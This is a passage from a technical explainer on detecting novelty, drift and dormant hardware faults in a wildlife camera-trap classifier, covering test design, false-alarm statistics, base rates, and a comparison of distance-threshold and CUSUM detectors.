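Comparing the updated cause with a frozen copy of the original makes the drift obvious. The average of 1,000 badger images has a standard error of about 0.03, so a shift of 0.3 is nearly ten standard errors and can be detected long before the total reaches 3. The program can keep using the updated cause for alarms but send a report when that cause has moved too far from the frozen copy. A reviewer then has to decide whether the badgers have grown winter coats, the lens has become dirty or the group now includes another species.

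### Changes that leave no trace in the data

Some changes don't affect the data until someone uses the system differently. Suppose the camera records only by day and its infrared flash fails. The daytime photographs don't change, so the fault appears only when someone switches the camera to night recording.

In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) call a change dormant if the observations have the same probability distribution with and without it. In their simulated machines, for instance, a robot's joint motor can weaken while the robot performs a task that doesn't use that joint. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for every observation, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior odds of a change unaltered. With a hazard rate of 1/1,000 per observation, the detector's probability that such a change has occurred rises to 63% after 1,000 observations, whether or not one has.

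Detecting a dormant change requires a deliberate test. Nguyen and Huynh's method moves one part of the machine, measures the response and compares it with the responses expected from a healthy part and a weakened one. It uses this comparison to update the probability that each part has changed. It chooses the next test by the expected reduction in risk per unit of cost. It then estimates the remaining strength and selects either an adjusted controller or a safe fallback for each possible future task.

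In one comparison with a fixed testing budget, the new method detected 75.6% of the changes, while the next best method detected 59.5%. Its detection rate ranged from 16.5% for a simulated humanoid robot to 99.5% for a simulated swimmer. Small faults can still go unnoticed. When a weakened part kept 70% of its strength, the new method did no better on later tasks than a simpler one, because the response was hard to distinguish from noise.

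The equivalent test for the camera is a scheduled night photograph of a reference card. Running stored photographs through the software is also useful, but it can't reveal a fault in the flash or lens.

### A test before launch

A realistic test has to preserve the order of events and contain novelty of known kinds:

1. Hold out whole classes, never random images from every class. Use some held-out classes to choose the settings and others for the final test, and include species that closely resemble the known ones.
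2. Replay the images in time order. Fit the model to the earliest period, choose the settings on the next and test on the last. Keep all frames from one visit together, and withhold each label until it would have been available in deployment.
3. Insert changes of known size at known times. These should include rare and frequent new species, shifts of half, one and three standard deviations, slow drift and changes in the proportions of familiar species.
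4. Include long stretches with no inserted change, to measure false alarms.
5. Repeat the test with different held-out classes and different times of change.

The replay should run the complete program, including updates, promotions and merges, because a test that freezes the model would miss the drift problem above. It should also keep the images in their original order, because shuffling them would spread a sudden change across the whole stream.

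The results should include at least four measurements. The first is false alarms per day, which shows the reviewers' workload. The second is missed novelty, reported separately for each held-out class because an average can hide one species that the detector never finds. The third is detection delay, the number of images between a change and its alarm. Averaging the delay only over detected changes makes an insensitive detector look fast, so the team should also report the share of changes detected within a fixed limit, such as 100 images. The fourth is the number of surplus causes for each true species, along with the share of images in them.

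If a detector gives no false alarms on N independent familiar images, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. For a detector that checks 30,000 images a day, it therefore takes about 90,000 familiar test images without an alarm to show, at that confidence, that it will average no more than one false alarm a day.

Measuring only false alarms or only missed novelties is not enough, because a detector can avoid false alarms by flagging nothing and missed novelties by flagging everything. Nguyen and Huynh's results show a similar problem with relying on one measurement. Their method lets weak evidence of a fault affect the repair only if the test result favours that fault over no fault. Removing this condition slightly improved average performance, but it raised the share of broken performance guarantees from 26.7% to 29.3%. It also reduced use of the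 safe fallback from 64% of cases to 15%.

### Comparison with simpler detectors

A test should compare the mixture with at least two simpler methods at the same false-alarm rate: a threshold on the distance from the nearest known class, and a standard changepoint test. With one well-known badger cause, the mixture's rule for a single image is a distance threshold at 4.3 standard deviations, so it must perform the same as the first method. This threshold gives about 16 false alarms per million images, as does a CUSUM chart designed for a shift of 1 with a limit of 9.2 nats.

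| Inserted change | Distance threshold | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| A new lens shifts every image by 1 | First flag after about 2,200 images | Alarm after about 19 images |
| One image in 1,000 shows a species centred on 5 | Flags 75% of its images | Responds to a few per cent of its images |
| Ten independent images in a row show a species centred on 3 | 62% chance of at least one flag | Alarm after about four images |

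The threshold is better at detecting isolated, unusual images, and the CUSUM chart is better at detecting small, persistent shifts. A test with only one kind of change would therefore unfairly favour one method. A deployed system can run both methods, but it will then have the false alarms of each.

The mixture can improve on a fixed distance limit when classes have different numbers of training images. A limit of 3.3 standard deviations gives one false alarm per 1,000 images for a normally distributed class with 1,000 training images. For a class with only ten, the expected rate is about 12 per 1,000, because the mean and standard deviation are estimated from so few images. The mixture accounts for this uncertainty by widening its predictive distribution. It can also group repeated novelties, which neither simpler method does. If the test shows no benefit from either ability, the simpler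 methods are preferable because they are easier to maintain.

### The effect of rare novelty

Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 90% of novel inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among a million inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |
| Total | 50,085 | 949,915 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 50,085 alarms are correct, or about one in 557. At 30,000 images a day and one minute per alarm, a reviewer would need 25 hours to check each day's alarms and would find at most three novel images.

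This detector could still have an excellent AUROC. If the scores of novel and familiar inputs are both normally distributed with the same spread, catching 90% of novel inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.98. For half the alarms to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, which requires an AUROC of about 0.9998 under the same assumptions. This difficulty does not appear in benchmarks with similar numbers of familiar and novel images.

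In the running example, the detector with α = 1 would find about 75 of the 100 novel images if they were all centred on 5, with 16 false alarms. With the skewed badger distribution, it would find the same 75 but raise about 1,390 false alarms. The shape of the tails therefore determines whether the detector is usable, even though the two badger distributions have the same mean and variance.

A second check on every flagged image helps only to a limited extent, because its mistakes are rarely independent of the first check's. Two networks will often get the same image wrong, such as a blurred photo of a badger. If the mistakes were independent and the error rates were the same, a second check would leave about 2,500 false alarms and 81 correct ones. Grouping similar alarms is usually more effective, provided that each group contains images of only one class.

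Reviewers can also use the base rate to check the model's probabilities. The Chinese restaurant process already includes a prior probability of novelty, so the probabilities need no further correction if that prior and the predictive densities are right. In that case, roughly 60% of the images given a novelty probability of about 60% should be novel. If reviewers find that only one in 500 is novel, the designer should first examine the tails of the known classes and then the prior.

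### Monitoring after launch

Reviewing alarms doesn't uncover the novel images the detector misses. The team should also inspect a random sample of unflagged images and run a fixed set of novel images through the software every week, without letting it learn from them. Because the test images stay the same, any change in the results comes from the software or its updated causes.

| Reading | Likely fault | What to check |
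|---|---|---|
| Alarms jump for many species at once | Abrupt regime change | Camera settings, lens and lighting |
| Alarms cluster beside one class, and reviewers recognise that class | Wrong shape for the class | Histogram, correlations and tails of its features |
| Many tiny causes, with a shrinking share of the images | Surplus causes | The summary method, and whether any tiny cause counts as known |
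| Several large causes with the same species name | Wrong shape, or a species with distinct appearances | Whether the causes can share a label |
| Alarms stay steady, but a cause moves away from its frozen copy | Drift hidden by updating | Recent images from that cause |
| Random checks find strangers in a known cause | Overlapping features or a bad merge | Another layer or network, and the record of merges |
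| The detector catches fewer of the fixed novel images | A wider known cause, a falling prior weight for novelty or a software fault | Recent updates, input counts and promotions |
| Species proportions change while single images look ordinary | Regime change without new features | A changepoint test on the species labels |
| A scheduled hardware test fails while daily readings stay normal | Dormant change | The component under test |
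| Far fewer alarms are correct than the probabilities imply | Badly calibrated densities or prior | Held-out familiar images from the same season |

A burst of alarms at one camera might come from a new lens or from a new species that visits every night. If the familiar animals also look different, the lens is the more likely cause. Harder cases can be resolved only by looking at the photographs, so the program should save the images behind each reading, along with the version of the model that scored them.

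The monitoring itself produces false alarms. If the team checks ten independent readings a day and each has a 1% chance of a false warning, there will be at least one false warning on nearly 10% of days. Requiring a larger deviation before warning reduces false alarms and only slightly delays the detection of lasting changes. A single changed result on the fixed image set can trigger a warning, because it has a definite cause that the team can trace.
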